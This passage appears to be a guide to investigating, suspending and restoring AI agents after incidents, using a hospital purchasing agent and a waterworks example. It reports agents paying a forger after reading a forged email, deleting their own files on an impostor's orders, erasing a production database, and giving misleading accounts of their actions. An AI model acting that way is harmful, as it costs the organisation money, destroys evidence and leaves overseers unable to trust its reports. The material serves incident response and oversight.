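An investigator needs to establish what the agent saw, what it was told to do, what it did, under whose authority, and what outside parties recorded. Suppose the text sent to the model on Monday included an email forged to look like it came from the supplier. The hospital then has to search for similar emails and check what else the agent did after reading them. If instead someone used a buyer's login to change the agent's instructions, the hospital has a stolen password or a dishonest employee.

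An incident may also happen without an attack. *Agent Incident Response* (2026), an article by the software vendor Kovrr, points out that incident procedures usually assume an attacker, but agent incidents often have none. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, likewise ask investigators to consider that a model working as intended may have produced a harmful result.

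| Record | What it can show | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and context | Everything the model received, including any forged email | Gateway or agent software, if either saves it |
| Tool calls and replies | What the agent requested, and what each system answered | Session transcript, gateway log |
| Memory | False details that the agent saved weeks earlier | The agent's files and databases |
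| Model and configuration version | Which model, settings and tools were in use | Configuration files, the provider's replies |
| Permission changes | Who raised a spending limit, and when | Identity service |
| Messages between agents | Whether another agent passed on the false details | Coordination software, mailboxes |
| Human approvals | Who approved a payment, and what they saw on screen | Purchasing system |
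| Outside records | Whether money moved, goods shipped or a pump ran | Bank, suppliers, sensors |

Investigators often find it hardest to establish who authorized an agent's action. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI assistant. When OpenClaw starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent's transcript labels the first agent's instructions as messages from a "user". An investigator who reads only that transcript could blame an employee for something no human requested.

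An approval record should include what the approver saw. If a buyer released the €60,000 from a screen that showed the supplier's name and the amount but not the account number, she could not have noticed that the account number had changed. The entry "approved by buyer 4" doesn't show what was on her screen.

### The traces one agent leaves

Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine (a simulated computer), copied its disk before and after each action, and compared the copies to see which files had changed. The session transcript held the most information. It contains the user's messages, each tool call with its result, and whatever reasoning the model provider returned. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript.

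Other records are much shorter-lived. When OpenClaw starts, it deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours, so a technician who restarts the agent on Thursday to see whether it still works could erase Tuesday's log. Entries in the register of sub-agents may disappear within an hour of the sub-agent starting. OpenClaw also doesn't keep the complete context it sends to the model, so an investigator has to piece it together from the transcript and files that may have changed since.

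The study covers one version of one program, and only what was on its disk. Gruber and Hilgert compared their findings with an earlier examination of AutoGen, Microsoft's software for running several agents together. That examination had recovered no structured record of tool calls. A deployer therefore has to find out what its own agent records. The deployer could have the agent perform ten known actions in a test system, then ask a colleague to reconstruct them from the records alone.

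### Which records vanish first

Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence from the most to the least short-lived, adapting an order that investigators use for ordinary computers:

1. The working memory of the AI chips, which the next request may overwrite
2. The full context sent to the model
3. Requests and replies in transit
4. The memory of the computer running the agent's software
5. Logs of requests and replies
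6. The document store that the agent searches
7. Records of tool calls, and the agent's saved memory
8. The trained model
9. The training data and the history of how developers built the model

The first three items usually survive only if someone has set up recording beforehand. The last two can survive for years, but the provider holds them. The hospital can normally access the items in the middle of the list, and it can also capture the second and third by routing traffic between the agent and the model through the gateway and saving it there.

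The paper presents its framework as a starting point that nobody has yet tested across real investigations. OpenClaw's tool records outlast its logs, which fits the order in one respect, but other systems may differ. At the waterworks, the local controller may store only a few days of water levels before overwriting them, so an engineer should copy the readings early too.

### Withdraw authority, then capture, then stop

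Speed and evidence seem to conflict, because careful copying takes time during which the agent can do more damage. Suspension largely resolves this, since it removes the agent's authority while leaving its software running. The hospital can work in this order:

1. Block the agent at the gateway and disable its accounts.
2. Turn off automatic deletion and automatic restarts.
3. Pause the virtual machine and save its memory and disk.
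4. Copy the logs, the agent's saved memory, its settings and the identity service's records.
5. Shut down the software.

Meanwhile, a second person asks the bank, the suppliers and the provider to keep their records. Blocking the agent before copying the machine stops it from acting while the copy is made, unless staff have missed a way around the block. If copying takes ten minutes and the agent performs 30 actions a minute, copying first would allow 300 more actions.

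Staff should pause the machine soon after the block, because an agent may keep sending requests after it loses its authority. The failed requests fill the log, and some agent software shortens older parts of a conversation to make room for new text. The saved copy may contain working passwords and patients' names, so it needs the same protection as the systems it came from. If the agent runs on a vendor's servers, the hospital can't pause the machine directly, so its contract should require the vendor to pause it on request.

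Staff sometimes have to give up evidence to stop harm. Roval AI's *When an AI agent causes harm* recommends disconnecting the agent but leaving it running in less serious incidents, and terminating it immediately if it is leaking data, losing money or endangering people. Losing money is too broad a reason to terminate, because blocking payments stops the loss without destroying evidence. The better test is whether the harm continues after the agent has lost its authority and no other quick measure would end it. For example, the agent's software might be sending out patients' files over a connection that nobody can find, or deleting backups stored on its own machine. A pumping agent might be sending dangerous commands over a cable that bypasses the controller. In such cases, staff should cut the power if that is the fastest safe way to end the harm, and note the reason in the decision log.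 They lose whatever was in the machine's memory, but the gateway's log and the bank's records survive.

With harm as fast as the PocketOS deletion, nobody has time to choose. The only evidence will be what other systems recorded automatically.

Repairs can destroy evidence as well. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) lists switching to a safe snapshot and rolling back to an earlier model as containment measures. Before doing either, the hospital should save the version that misbehaved, along with the forged email and any false entry in the agent's memory. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to inform the authorities of a serious incident before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

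### What only the provider knows

A provider may update or retire a model between the incident and the investigation. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an action and the exact model, settings and documents behind it. No standard mechanism provides this yet. The hospital can at least save the model name and version that come with each reply, but the provider may change the model without changing its name.

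*FALC* (2026), a paper on the traces that AI systems leave, points out that usage and billing records may be the only evidence investigators have when they can't access the model itself. For example, if the provider charged for 500 calls on Monday but the hospital's gateway recorded 430, the other 70 took another route, perhaps because someone was using a stolen key.

In recent years, providers have commonly deleted business customers' requests and replies after about 30 days by default, and some customers arrange for the provider to keep nothing. When OpenAI's agent entered the Australian Medicare portal, apparently nobody knew for 54 days. If a hospital took that long to notice a problem, a record kept for 30 days would already be gone. Hospitals should therefore save their own copies as they go and check the retention terms in their contracts.

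### Why a rerun may not reproduce the event

Investigators can often test an ordinary program by giving it the same input again. Gruber and Hilgert could not make OpenClaw behave identically across runs, even when they held constant everything they could control. When they asked it for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks.

Running an agent again may not reproduce its original actions. The model generates text partly at random, so the same input can lead to different tool calls. The software also assembles the context afresh for each run, and small differences in the agent's memory can change it. Outside services can return different results at different times, as when a supplier's stock changes.

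A rerun can still be informative if the hospital repeats it many times in a test system with a simulated bank. Suppose the agent pays the forger in 30 of 100 runs when the context includes the forged email, and in none of 100 runs without it. The email can evidently cause the payment, so it probably caused Monday's, though the reruns don't prove that it did. A few runs without a payment prove little, because if the email works 5% of the time, 20 runs have a 36% chance of producing no payment (0.95 to the power of 20).

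The strength of a conclusion also depends on who is investigating. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe an invented case in which a financial adviser's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The provider can inspect the model and its training data, and traces the behaviour to poisoned examples with high confidence. The firm can study its own logs and documents, and reaches a medium-confidence finding about how the assistant behaved in use. A regulator sees only the outputs of a model that has since changed, and can't tell whether the fault lay in the model or in what it read. Investigators should therefore report how confident they are in each claim and what evidence they could not get.

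### The agent's own account

When an agent is asked why it made a payment, the model generates new text from whatever is in its context. This answer may sound convincing whether or not it is true. An attacker who controls the agent may also have instructed it to mislead.

The reasoning that a model produced at the time is better evidence, but it is incomplete. Providers of several leading models return only a summary or an encrypted version. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from one Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, comprehensive and insightful, but they also cite tests in which models often failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers. The summaries can help investigators decide where to look, but investigators shouldn't treat them as proof of why a model acted.

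AgentDFIR, an open-source investigation tool, labels each action by the evidence for it. Applied to the forged invoice, its labels might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk asked the agent to update the bank details | The clerk's message | Requested |
| The agent telephoned the supplier to check them | Only the agent's statement | Reported |
| The agent approved the €60,000 payment | A tool call in the transcript | Observed |
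| The money left the hospital's account | The tool call and the bank's statement | Corroborated |
| The agent emailed the supplier for confirmation | The mail server shows that it sent nothing | Contradicted |

The tool describes the second kind of evidence as "narrative, not proof". Its sixth label, "unknown", is for actions with too little evidence either way. An investigator should expect to use that label often, and shouldn't give a claim a stronger label just because the agent repeats it.

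### Protecting the records

Agents have already destroyed records. *Agents of Chaos* describes one that deleted its own files on an impostor's orders, and another agent reportedly erased PocketOS's production database. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend isolating agents so they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs or audit records until a human reviews it.

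At the hospital, the gateway could write each entry to a log that accepts additions but no changes. A copy could go every few minutes to a separate account that neither the agent nor the staff who run it can alter. This also protects those staff from later accusations that they edited the copy. The bank's and suppliers' own records add another check.

To detect changes, the hospital can compute a hash for each file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Altering even one character almost certainly produces a different code. If each log entry also includes the hash of the one before, removing an entry from the middle creates a detectable mismatch. The hospital could email the day's last hash to its outside auditor. If an attacker then rewrote the whole log, its last hash would no longer match the auditor's copy. A hash can show only that a record hasn't changed since the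 hash was computed, not that the agent's original entry was true.

Comparing sources can reveal tampering that a hash misses. In OpenClaw, a tool call that appears in the runtime log but not in the session transcript may mean that someone edited the transcript. Investigators should first rule out a clock error, because a bank's clock may run two minutes ahead of a hospital's. Whoever copies a record should note how far the source system's clock differs from a common reference.

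A court or regulator will also want to know who has handled the evidence. The custody record might show that a technician copied the agent's machine at 10:14 on Tuesday while a colleague watched, along with the hash and the locked cabinet that holds the drive. Every later transfer gets its own line. Investigators work on copies and leave the original untouched.

### How long to keep them

The AI Act's logging rules are less demanding than the rules on procurement records.

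| Rule | What it covers | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers' logs from high-risk systems | Six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Providers' logs from high-risk systems | The same |
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Providers' technical documentation for high-risk systems | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |
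| EU procurement and utilities directives | Documents that justify decisions in a procurement procedure | Three years after awarding the contract |
| UK Procurement Act 2023 | Records that explain important award decisions, and related messages with suppliers | Three years after signing the contract |
| US federal procurement rules | Federal agencies' contract files | Generally six years after final payment |

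The AI Act's logging rules don't apply yet, and hospital purchasing isn't on the Act's high-risk list. The European Commission's *Article 26* page also shows that deployers have to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* explains that providers and deployers are each responsible for the logs they control. If a software company stores the agent's logs, the hospital may have no duty to keep them and no copy when it needs one. The hospital should make regular log exports a term of the contract.

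The procurement rules can apply to an agent's records even if the AI Act doesn't. Suppose an agent ranks the offers for a catheter contract on 1 November 2026, and the hospital awards the contract on 1 March 2027. If the hospital relied on that ranking, it needs to keep the offers, the agent's instructions and the result until at least 1 March 2030 to justify its decision. That is three years and four months after the agent ranked the offers. If the hospital deletes the log after six months, it could be unable to explain why a bidder lost. Scotland has its own procurement rules, and US state and city hospitals generally follow state law.

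The agent's mailbox contains patients' names, and the GDPR allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as the purpose requires. An investigator rarely needs the names to trace a payment, so the hospital can replace them with codes in a working copy. It can keep the original unedited, because any edit would change its hash, and encrypt it with access for two named people. The GDPR still applies to the working copy because the hospital can link the codes to patients, so both copies need a deletion date.

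### Legal holds

A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting records that may matter in a dispute, whatever their normal deletion date. In US federal courts, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records once it should expect a lawsuit, and a judge may penalise a party that fails to do so and loses them. In England and Wales, lawyers must tell their clients to preserve relevant documents as soon as litigation is contemplated. The rules vary among EU countries.

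The hospital should impose a hold on the first day, since it may claim the €60,000 from its bank or insurer, and the supplier may still demand payment. The hold should cover the agent's records from the earliest suspicious date, the related emails and the buyers' approvals. Someone then has to turn off automatic deletion in each system and write to the provider, because an internal memo won't stop the provider from deleting records after 30 days.

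A hold can cover far more data than the people affected expect. In May 2025, a US judge in the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had erased. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and its obligation to keep saving new material ended that September. The GDPR lets an organisation refuse an erasure request if it needs the data for a legal claim, but this doesn't justify keeping every patient's name indefinitely. A lawyer should review the hold every few months and end it in writing when the dispute is over.

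### What to keep in full

Suppose a hospital group runs 200 agents, each making 500 calls a day to models and tools, and each call takes up 20 KB.

200 × 500 × 20 KB = 2 GB a day

Over six months (183 days), that comes to 366 GB, which fits on a laptop. If the group saves the full context, at 200 KB per call, the total is about 3.7 TB. At an assumed price of €0.02 per gigabyte a month, storing that much costs about €73 a month, or €220 for three copies. Three years of full records come to about 22 TB. Storage cost is therefore a poor reason to discard evidence, although searching the records and protecting the personal data in them cost more.

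Agent software typically resends the instructions, tool descriptions and earlier conversation with each call, so the group can shrink the records by saving repeated text once and referring to it by its hash. If 180 KB of each 200 KB call repeats stored text, the six-month total falls back to roughly 366 GB, and an investigator can still reassemble exactly what the model received.

Random sampling is riskier, because if the group saves one call in ten, it has a 90% chance of missing the one in which the forged email first reached the agent. A better approach is to keep everything for six months, then decide by type of action. Records of payments, orders, changes to supplier details, permission changes and approvals stay in full, with their context, for as long as the procurement rules or a legal hold require. For routine stock checks, the group can delete the context but should keep the time,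 item and quantity, because when an agent has dropped an item from the reorder list, the only trace may be a series of low stock readings with no order after them.

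## Returning authority and settling unfinished work

When an agent returns to service, it resumes from its own records, which stopped when it was suspended. Since then, buyers have placed orders by telephone, the bank has held some payments, and suppliers have shipped goods. Unless staff update the agent's records first, it will repeat work that people have already done. Returning authority therefore begins with reconciliation, which means checking the organisation's records against those of suppliers, banks and equipment to establish what happened.

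### Completed, failed and unknown

Staff have been listing unfinished actions since the first hour of the suspension. They now sort each one by its outcome.

| Outcome | What proves it | What staff do next |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | The supplier's order record, the bank's statement, a sensor reading | Record it, and correct it if the action was wrong |
| Failed | The recipient confirms that it refused or never received the request, and has nothing queued | Place a new order if the hospital still needs the item |
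| Unknown | No answer, or records that disagree | Ask the recipient before doing anything else |

An error message doesn't prove that an action failed. If a hospital's program sends an order and gets no reply within 30 seconds, it reports a timeout. The order may have been lost on the way to the supplier, or the supplier may have accepted it and the reply was lost. The hospital can't tell which happened from the timeout alone. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*, an opinion column, makes the same distinction between an unsuccessful request and an unsuccessful transaction. An apparent failure can also turn into a success later. Wang and Liu raise the case of an online shop that closes an order because no payment has arrived, and then receives confirmation of the payment.

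Some actions are only partly complete. If the supplier has shipped 25 of 40 boxes, staff should split the entry into 25 shipped and 15 outstanding, or someone will reorder all 40.

Staff should first settle the unknown actions that affect the scarcest items. A call to the supplier is usually enough, but the supplier may have problems too. NHS England's *Stryker Medical* (2026), a letter to English hospitals, describes a cyberattack that halted a medical equipment maker's production and disrupted its shipping and distribution. A hospital that can't get an answer from such a supplier has to leave the order marked as unknown and plan as if it won't arrive.

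When the outcome of a command is unknown, an operator at the waterworks checks the equipment. For example, if the log doesn't show whether a valve closed, the operator checks the valve's position and the flow through the pipe.

### Blind retry and the single-use reference number

A blind retry repeats an action without checking whether the earlier attempt worked. Much software retries automatically because repeating most requests is harmless. An agent can safely check a stock level twice, but repeating an order can duplicate the purchase. Similarly, it can safely repeat "start pump 2", but sending "raise the flow by 10%" twice raises the flow by 21%.

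A single-use reference number, which engineers call an idempotency key, lets the recipient recognise a repeat:

1. The purchasing system creates a number before the first attempt and saves it with the order.
2. It sends the same number with every attempt at that order.
3. If the supplier's system has not seen the number before, it processes the order and stores the number with the result.
4. If it has seen the number, it returns the first result and ships nothing more.

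Protection against duplicates fails if the agent's software restarts and gives the old order a new number. It also fails if the supplier deletes its stored numbers after a day, since the suspension may last three weeks. A reference that only appears on a bank statement may offer no protection, so the hospital should ask its bank whether it rejects duplicates.

People can also cause duplicate orders despite these numbers. Suppose the agent's order never reached the supplier, and a buyer has since ordered the same catheters by telephone. When the agent retries, the supplier doesn't recognize the number and accepts a second order. Buyers who take over an order should therefore quote the agent's number and ask the supplier to record it.

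Eurasia Review warns against treating a stored approval as permanent. Even if an old order still has a valid number, the buyer may no longer want the goods because the price has changed or the operation has been cancelled. The purchasing system should therefore check the approval again before sending the order.

### An order for forty catheters

Suppose the hospital uses 10 cardiac catheters a day and has 20 on the shelf on Tuesday morning. At 09:59 the agent orders 40 more, at €400 each, for delivery on Wednesday. The supplier accepts. At 10:00 the hospital suspends the agent and closes its mailbox, so the confirmation never reaches it. The agent last recorded the order as "awaiting confirmation".

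If someone restores the agent that afternoon without reconciling, it sends the order again under a new number. The supplier ships 80 catheters, and the hospital spends €16,000 more than it intended. If the software retries five times, the hospital may receive 240.

Cancelling without checking is more dangerous. At 15:30 a buyer sees "awaiting confirmation", assumes the order failed, emails the supplier to cancel it, and then places a new one. The supplier takes the 40 catheters off the evening's delivery. Orders for next-day delivery closed at 15:00, so the replacement arrives at noon on Thursday. The hospital uses its last catheter on Wednesday evening and has none for Thursday morning's operations.

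A two-minute call would have avoided both outcomes. The buyer asks whether the supplier has the order, how many catheters it covers and when they will arrive. She writes the answer and the clerk's name in the shared list and marks the order as confirmed in the purchasing system. She also makes sure somebody removes the task from the agent's saved list, because otherwise the agent may retry it when it returns.

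Sometimes ordering twice is the right decision. If nobody at the supplier answers by 14:45, the buyer can order 40 more from another company and accept that both deliveries may arrive. Spending €16,000 on catheters that the hospital will use within days is better than cancelling operations. Unlike the agent, the buyer knows she may be ordering twice and can arrange to return the surplus.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

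A Microsoft outage on 12 and 13 November showed how organisations resume work after losing a shared system. According to The Straits Times' *Most Microsoft services in S’pore restored after outage* (2026), Microsoft traced it to a problem from an earlier network upgrade, which surfaced after a later change, and said that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents were involved. The outage lasted more than 24 hours and affected features that depend on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.

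The Microsoft outage could still have affected agents. Information Age's *Major Microsoft outage hits Outlook, Teams, more* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had problems with the connectors that link Claude and ChatGPT to Microsoft's services. A purchasing agent that used such a connector to read suppliers' confirmations might have found none.

The missing emails may only have been delayed. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Admits Outage Fix 'Is Not Taking as Expected'* (2026) reports that Microsoft extended the time limit for delayed messages to 48 hours so that they could still arrive. An agent that reordered after an hour without a reply could have placed many duplicate orders before the first confirmation arrived. Microsoft also warned that restored services might stop responding again once traffic returned, so a hospital shouldn't release its whole backlog to suppliers on the first morning.

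According to Eurasia Review, the council of Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online services closed through the weekend even as Microsoft restored service. It reopened them one by one after checks, and all were working by the afternoon of Monday 16 November. Residents could still pay at the council's offices in the meantime, which allowed the council to reopen slowly. Life.ru's *Сбой Microsoft парализовал работу госучреждений Новой Зеландии* ("Microsoft failure paralyses New Zealand's government offices") also reports the closure of online payments and building applications, but not how they reopened.

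Eurasia Review reports that Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) suspended court deadlines for 12 and 13 November because lawyers could not reliably receive the emailed codes they needed to file documents. After an earlier system failure, CNJ (2026) had also suspended deadlines that fell between 16 and 20 March and set 23 March as the day they would resume. In a still earlier decision, CNJ (2025) reasoned that lawyers might otherwise miss deadlines through no fault of their own, harming their clients.

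England's NHS Supply Chain, which delivers goods to hospitals, had delays to inbound orders and to referral forms for home deliveries, but its warehouses and transport kept running. Eurasia Review adds that suppliers could use a portal and staff could telephone customers. NHS Supply Chain's *Existing Suppliers* describes a portal where suppliers can check stock and amend orders, which gives both sides a record to compare when emails go missing. Elsewhere in the health service, staff used "other IT systems or paper records", according to Arab News' *England’s health service triggers contingency after Microsoft outage*. Someone has to enter these records before an agent resumes, or it will order from stock figures that are a day old.

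The outage also showed that the failure of one service can lock people out of others, a weakness that a suspended agent's deployer should look for. Worcestershire County Council's staff and partners couldn't log in to its social care portals because the login codes came by email, IBTimes UK reports. If a hospital's duty manager needs an emailed code to suspend the agent, she can't do so while email is down. Eurasia Review points out that the agent, the override and the backup can look like three separate systems but depend on one login service.

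None of these organisations is known to have had an agent waiting to retry its work, so the outage does not show how agents behave after service returns. This question will come up more often with agents such as Copilot Autopilot, which Microsoft began offering to some customers on 17 November. Copilot Autopilot has its own identity, memory and tools, and can follow up on recurring work.

### Tenders the agent had begun to evaluate

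Public buyers also have unfinished work with competing suppliers, who have a legal right to equal treatment. If the hospital suspends its agent while the agent is answering bidders' questions about a catheter contract, staff should send every answer to all bidders, including any the agent had given to only one of them. The EU's procurement directive requires the buyer to extend the deadline if it changes the tender documents significantly, or answers a timely question less than six days before offers are due.

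The extension must give bidders enough time to use the answers. After a cyberattack on a different Hamilton, in Canada, the city waived late fees for dog licences until 30 days after its online renewal service returned, according to the City of Hamilton's *Roadmap will guide recovery, restoration and rebuilding phases*. A buyer can likewise count the extension from the day its tender portal works again.

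If the agent has already scored the offers, people who have not seen its scores should evaluate them afresh. They have to use the criteria and weights that the hospital published, even if the incident has changed the hospital's priorities. Suppose the agent gave supplier A 82 points and supplier B 80, but overlooked a test certificate in B's offer. The new evaluators give B 83 and A 82, so B wins. The hospital should use only the new scores, because averaging them with the agent's would put A ahead again because of a known error.

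If an attacker read the agent's mailbox before the deadline and passed one bidder's price to another, the offers are no longer independent, and evaluating them again can't fix that. The hospital may have to cancel the procedure and start again. If the offers would expire during the delay, it also has to ask every bidder to keep its offer open longer.

The hospital then announces the new result and starts a new standstill period, the pause in which losing bidders can object before the buyer signs. Under the EU's remedies directive, this period lasts at least ten calendar days if the buyer sends the decision electronically. If the hospital sends it on Monday 7 December, it can sign on Friday 18 December at the earliest. If a bidder asks an independent review body to examine the award, the hospital cannot sign until that body has at least decided on interim measures. The hospital needs a way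 to buy catheters in the meantime, such as the framework agreement it set up in advance with a second supplier.

### Contracts the agent helped to award

A contract the hospital has already signed is harder to undo. Under the remedies directive, a court must declare a contract ineffective only for certain serious breaches, such as awarding it without a required notice or signing it during the standstill period in a way that deprives a bidder of its remedy. If the evaluation was faulty, many national laws leave the losing bidder with a claim for damages. Even where a contract would be ineffective, a court may keep it in force for overriding reasons of general interest, which could matter if the contract is the hospital's only source of catheters.

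Staff can often tell quickly whether the agent could have changed the result. Suppose the agent scored only delivery times, worth 10 points out of 100, and gave the winner 8 and the runner-up 5. The winner led by 14 points overall. In the worst case, the winner deserved 0 for delivery times and the runner-up deserved 10. The gap would shrink by 8 + 5 = 13 points, and the winner would still lead by 1. The hospital can record this calculation and keep the contract. If the lead had been 12 points, the hospital would have to evaluate the delivery times again.

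The shortcut doesn't work if the agent also drafted the criteria or excluded a bidder, because it may then have shaped the competition. If a fresh evaluation would have produced a different winner, the hospital needs legal advice before it acts. It may have no contractual right to terminate, and it can't simply renegotiate, since a substantial change to a public contract normally requires a new competition. One cautious option is to buy only essential quantities while it prepares that competition.

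### Conditions for return

Perez observes that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect staged returns that depend on evidence of a fix, like the one Fable 5 went through. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on safe robots, offers a useful standard. It holds that a robot should resume only once people have resolved the condition that stopped it and renewed its authority. It also recommends that organisations validate a correction before the system returns to service.

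For the purchasing agent, this leads to five conditions:

| Condition | Evidence the hospital should ask for |
|---|---|
| Staff know the cause, or have bounded it | A reconstruction of the event, or proof that a remaining fault can't reach payments or orders |
| The fix works on the recorded event | Repeated runs with the original forged email and variations of it |
| Staff have replaced every credential | New keys work, and every old one fails |
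| The fallback still has its staff | A rota for the coming weeks that doesn't rely on exhausted buyers |
| Someone other than the agent's owner approves | Signatures from the heads of IT security and purchasing |

Staff won't always find the cause, but they can narrow it down. If they show that every false instruction arrived by email, for instance, they can return the agent to service without access to its mailbox. The hospital should then expand the agent's authority more slowly than it would if staff had found the cause.

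A few successful runs aren't enough to prove a fix. If the repaired agent is given the recorded email 300 times and refuses to pay the forger every time, the hospital can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of attempts with that email would succeed. An agent that still failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of passing all 300 runs (0.99 to the power of 300). But the next forged email will have different wording, so the test doesn't show how the agent will respond to it. A rule at the bank that blocks payments to new accounts until a person confirms them protects against both the recorded email and reworded ones.

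Eurasia Review proposes a further test, which the hospital could make part of the second condition. A simulated supplier accepts an order without sending a confirmation, an employee verifies the order through another channel, and the hospital then restores the agent's connection. The agent passes if the hospital ends up with exactly one authorised purchase.

The fifth condition is that the people who want to reinstate the agent can't make that decision alone. Wang and Liu argue that doing a piece of work doesn't give someone the authority to accept its risks. Their framework is a theory of software teams that still needs testing in practice, but the principle is useful here. The head of the agent project presents the evidence, and the heads of IT security and purchasing must both agree. If either refuses, the agent stays suspended.

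### Returning authority in stages

Even a good test covers only some of the situations the agent will face in service, so the hospital should return the agent's authority gradually. The figures below are examples.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What it must achieve | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Read stock and contracts, and list items that are running low | It misses no item that the buyers find | 3 working days |
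| Draft | Prepare orders that buyers release | Buyers correct fewer than 1% of drafts, and it accepts none of 60 planted forgeries | 5 working days |
| Small reversible actions | Order up to €500 from approved suppliers, if a buyer can still cancel | No more than two wrong essential orders on any day | 10 working days |
| Full scope | Order up to €5,000, and approve payments that match an order | Daily samples agree with suppliers' and the bank's records | Daily checks for 20 working days |

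A week without incidents is weak evidence about a rare danger. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that an absence of recorded harm may reflect limited use, cautious operators, poor reporting or luck. If real forgeries arrive twice a year, the agent could pass through every stage without encountering one, so the hospital has to plant test forgeries. An agent that accepts one forgery in twenty has a 95% chance of accepting at least one of 60 planted forgeries.

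Each stage also needs to last long enough to include the agent's recurring jobs. The agent can produce a thousand drafts in a test from Tuesday to Thursday, but that test will miss a job that runs every Monday.

Returning authority in stages relieves the buyers before the agent has all its authority back. Suppose the draft stage begins ten working days after the suspension, when 2,500 less urgent orders are waiting. Six buyers can check 450 drafts a day, which covers the 400 new orders and 50 from the backlog. After five days, 2,250 are left. If the agent can then place 250 small orders a day on its own, two buyers can check the other 150 new orders, and the remaining four can check 300 backlog orders a day, clearing the backlog in eight more working days. The agent should draft the backlog orders afresh from current stock, because some will no longer be needed.

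The hospital should set the rules for going back before the first stage starts. Any forbidden act, such as an attempt to add a supplier, leads to immediate suspension. If the agent misses a target, it goes back one stage and the clock for that stage restarts. After two such setbacks in 60 days, the approvers examine all five conditions again. The robotics survey similarly recommends limiting repeated automatic attempts at recovery, because they can cause delay and extra work even if none does serious harm.

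Later changes may require retesting. The survey's examples include new models, tools, users and cloud services, although a minor change may need only a few targeted tests. The hospital could send the agent back to the draft stage whenever the provider replaces its model.

The waterworks can return control in the same stages. Its agent first reads the sensors and predicts the tower's level, then proposes schedules for an operator to approve. Next it controls one pump while the local controller keeps the water above the 800 cubic metres held in reserve. The utility returns the other pumps to the agent only after it has run the first through at least one weekend and one hot day, because demand is different on those days. If the water falls to the reserve level, the controller takes over and the agent goes back to proposing schedules.

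### Restarting too early, or never

The burden of a suspension is visible every day, while the risk of restarting is easy to underestimate. The finance director sees overtime, the buyers are tired, and the head of the agent project may fear that the hospital will learn to manage without the agents. Technical staff can also assume that repairing a fault has solved the underlying problem, as OpenAI's staff did when they resumed their tests in early July.

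Estimating the benefit of waiting makes the pressure easier to resist. Suppose each working day of suspension costs €4,000, and a compromised agent with full authority could lose the hospital €2 million. Staff estimate a 5% chance that the attacker still has a way in. If another five days of searching would cut that to 2%, the hospital should wait, because it would spend €20,000 to reduce its expected loss by €60,000. If five more days after that would cut the chance only to 1.5%, the hospital would spend another €20,000 to reduce its expected loss by €10,000, so the agent should instead enter the first stage, where it can't spend anything.

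A suspension can also drag on because the person who returns the agent may be blamed for the next incident, while nobody is blamed for leaving it suspended. Meanwhile the backlog grows, and an impatient department may connect its own assistant to a buyer's account, without limits or a log. Every suspension should therefore have a decision date, perhaps 30 days after it began. By then the approvers have to start the first stage of returning authority, extend the suspension to a new date with a written reason, or permanently withdraw the agent's authority. If they miss the date, the matter goes to the hospital's board. The agent stays suspended, because restoring it automatically would reward delay by the people who are supposed to check it.

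### Withdrawing authority for good

The hospital should end the agent's authority permanently if staff can neither find nor bound the cause, if the same failure returns after a fix, or if the hospital can't keep enough people to run without the agent. An unhelpful provider can also be reason enough to end it. If the provider won't disclose which model version was running, the hospital may be unable to test the fix on the system that failed.

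Sometimes the agent is safe enough but no longer worth having. Suppose it saves the hospital €150,000 a year. After the incident, the hospital adds checks that cost €90,000 a year and drills that cost €30,000. It also estimates that it still has a 2% chance each year of losing €2 million, which is an expected loss of €40,000. The agent now costs the hospital €10,000 a year more than it saves.

An operator can permanently withdraw one of an agent's powers and restore the rest. If approving payments accounts for most of the remaining risk but little of the saving, the agent could go back to ordering without the authority to approve invoices. At the waterworks, the utility might keep using the agent's forecasts but leave the pumps to the local controller permanently, and accept a higher electricity bill.

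A permanent withdrawal needs its own plan, because the hospital designed its fallback to last a few weeks. At 25 orders per buyer per day, 400 daily orders would take 16 buyers, ten more than the hospital has. If simple reorder rules handled 240 of those orders, seven buyers could place the rest. The hospital should hire the seventh buyer and set up those rules before it ends the agent's contract. It should also delete the agent's accounts and keys, and keep the records for as long as the law or a dispute requires.
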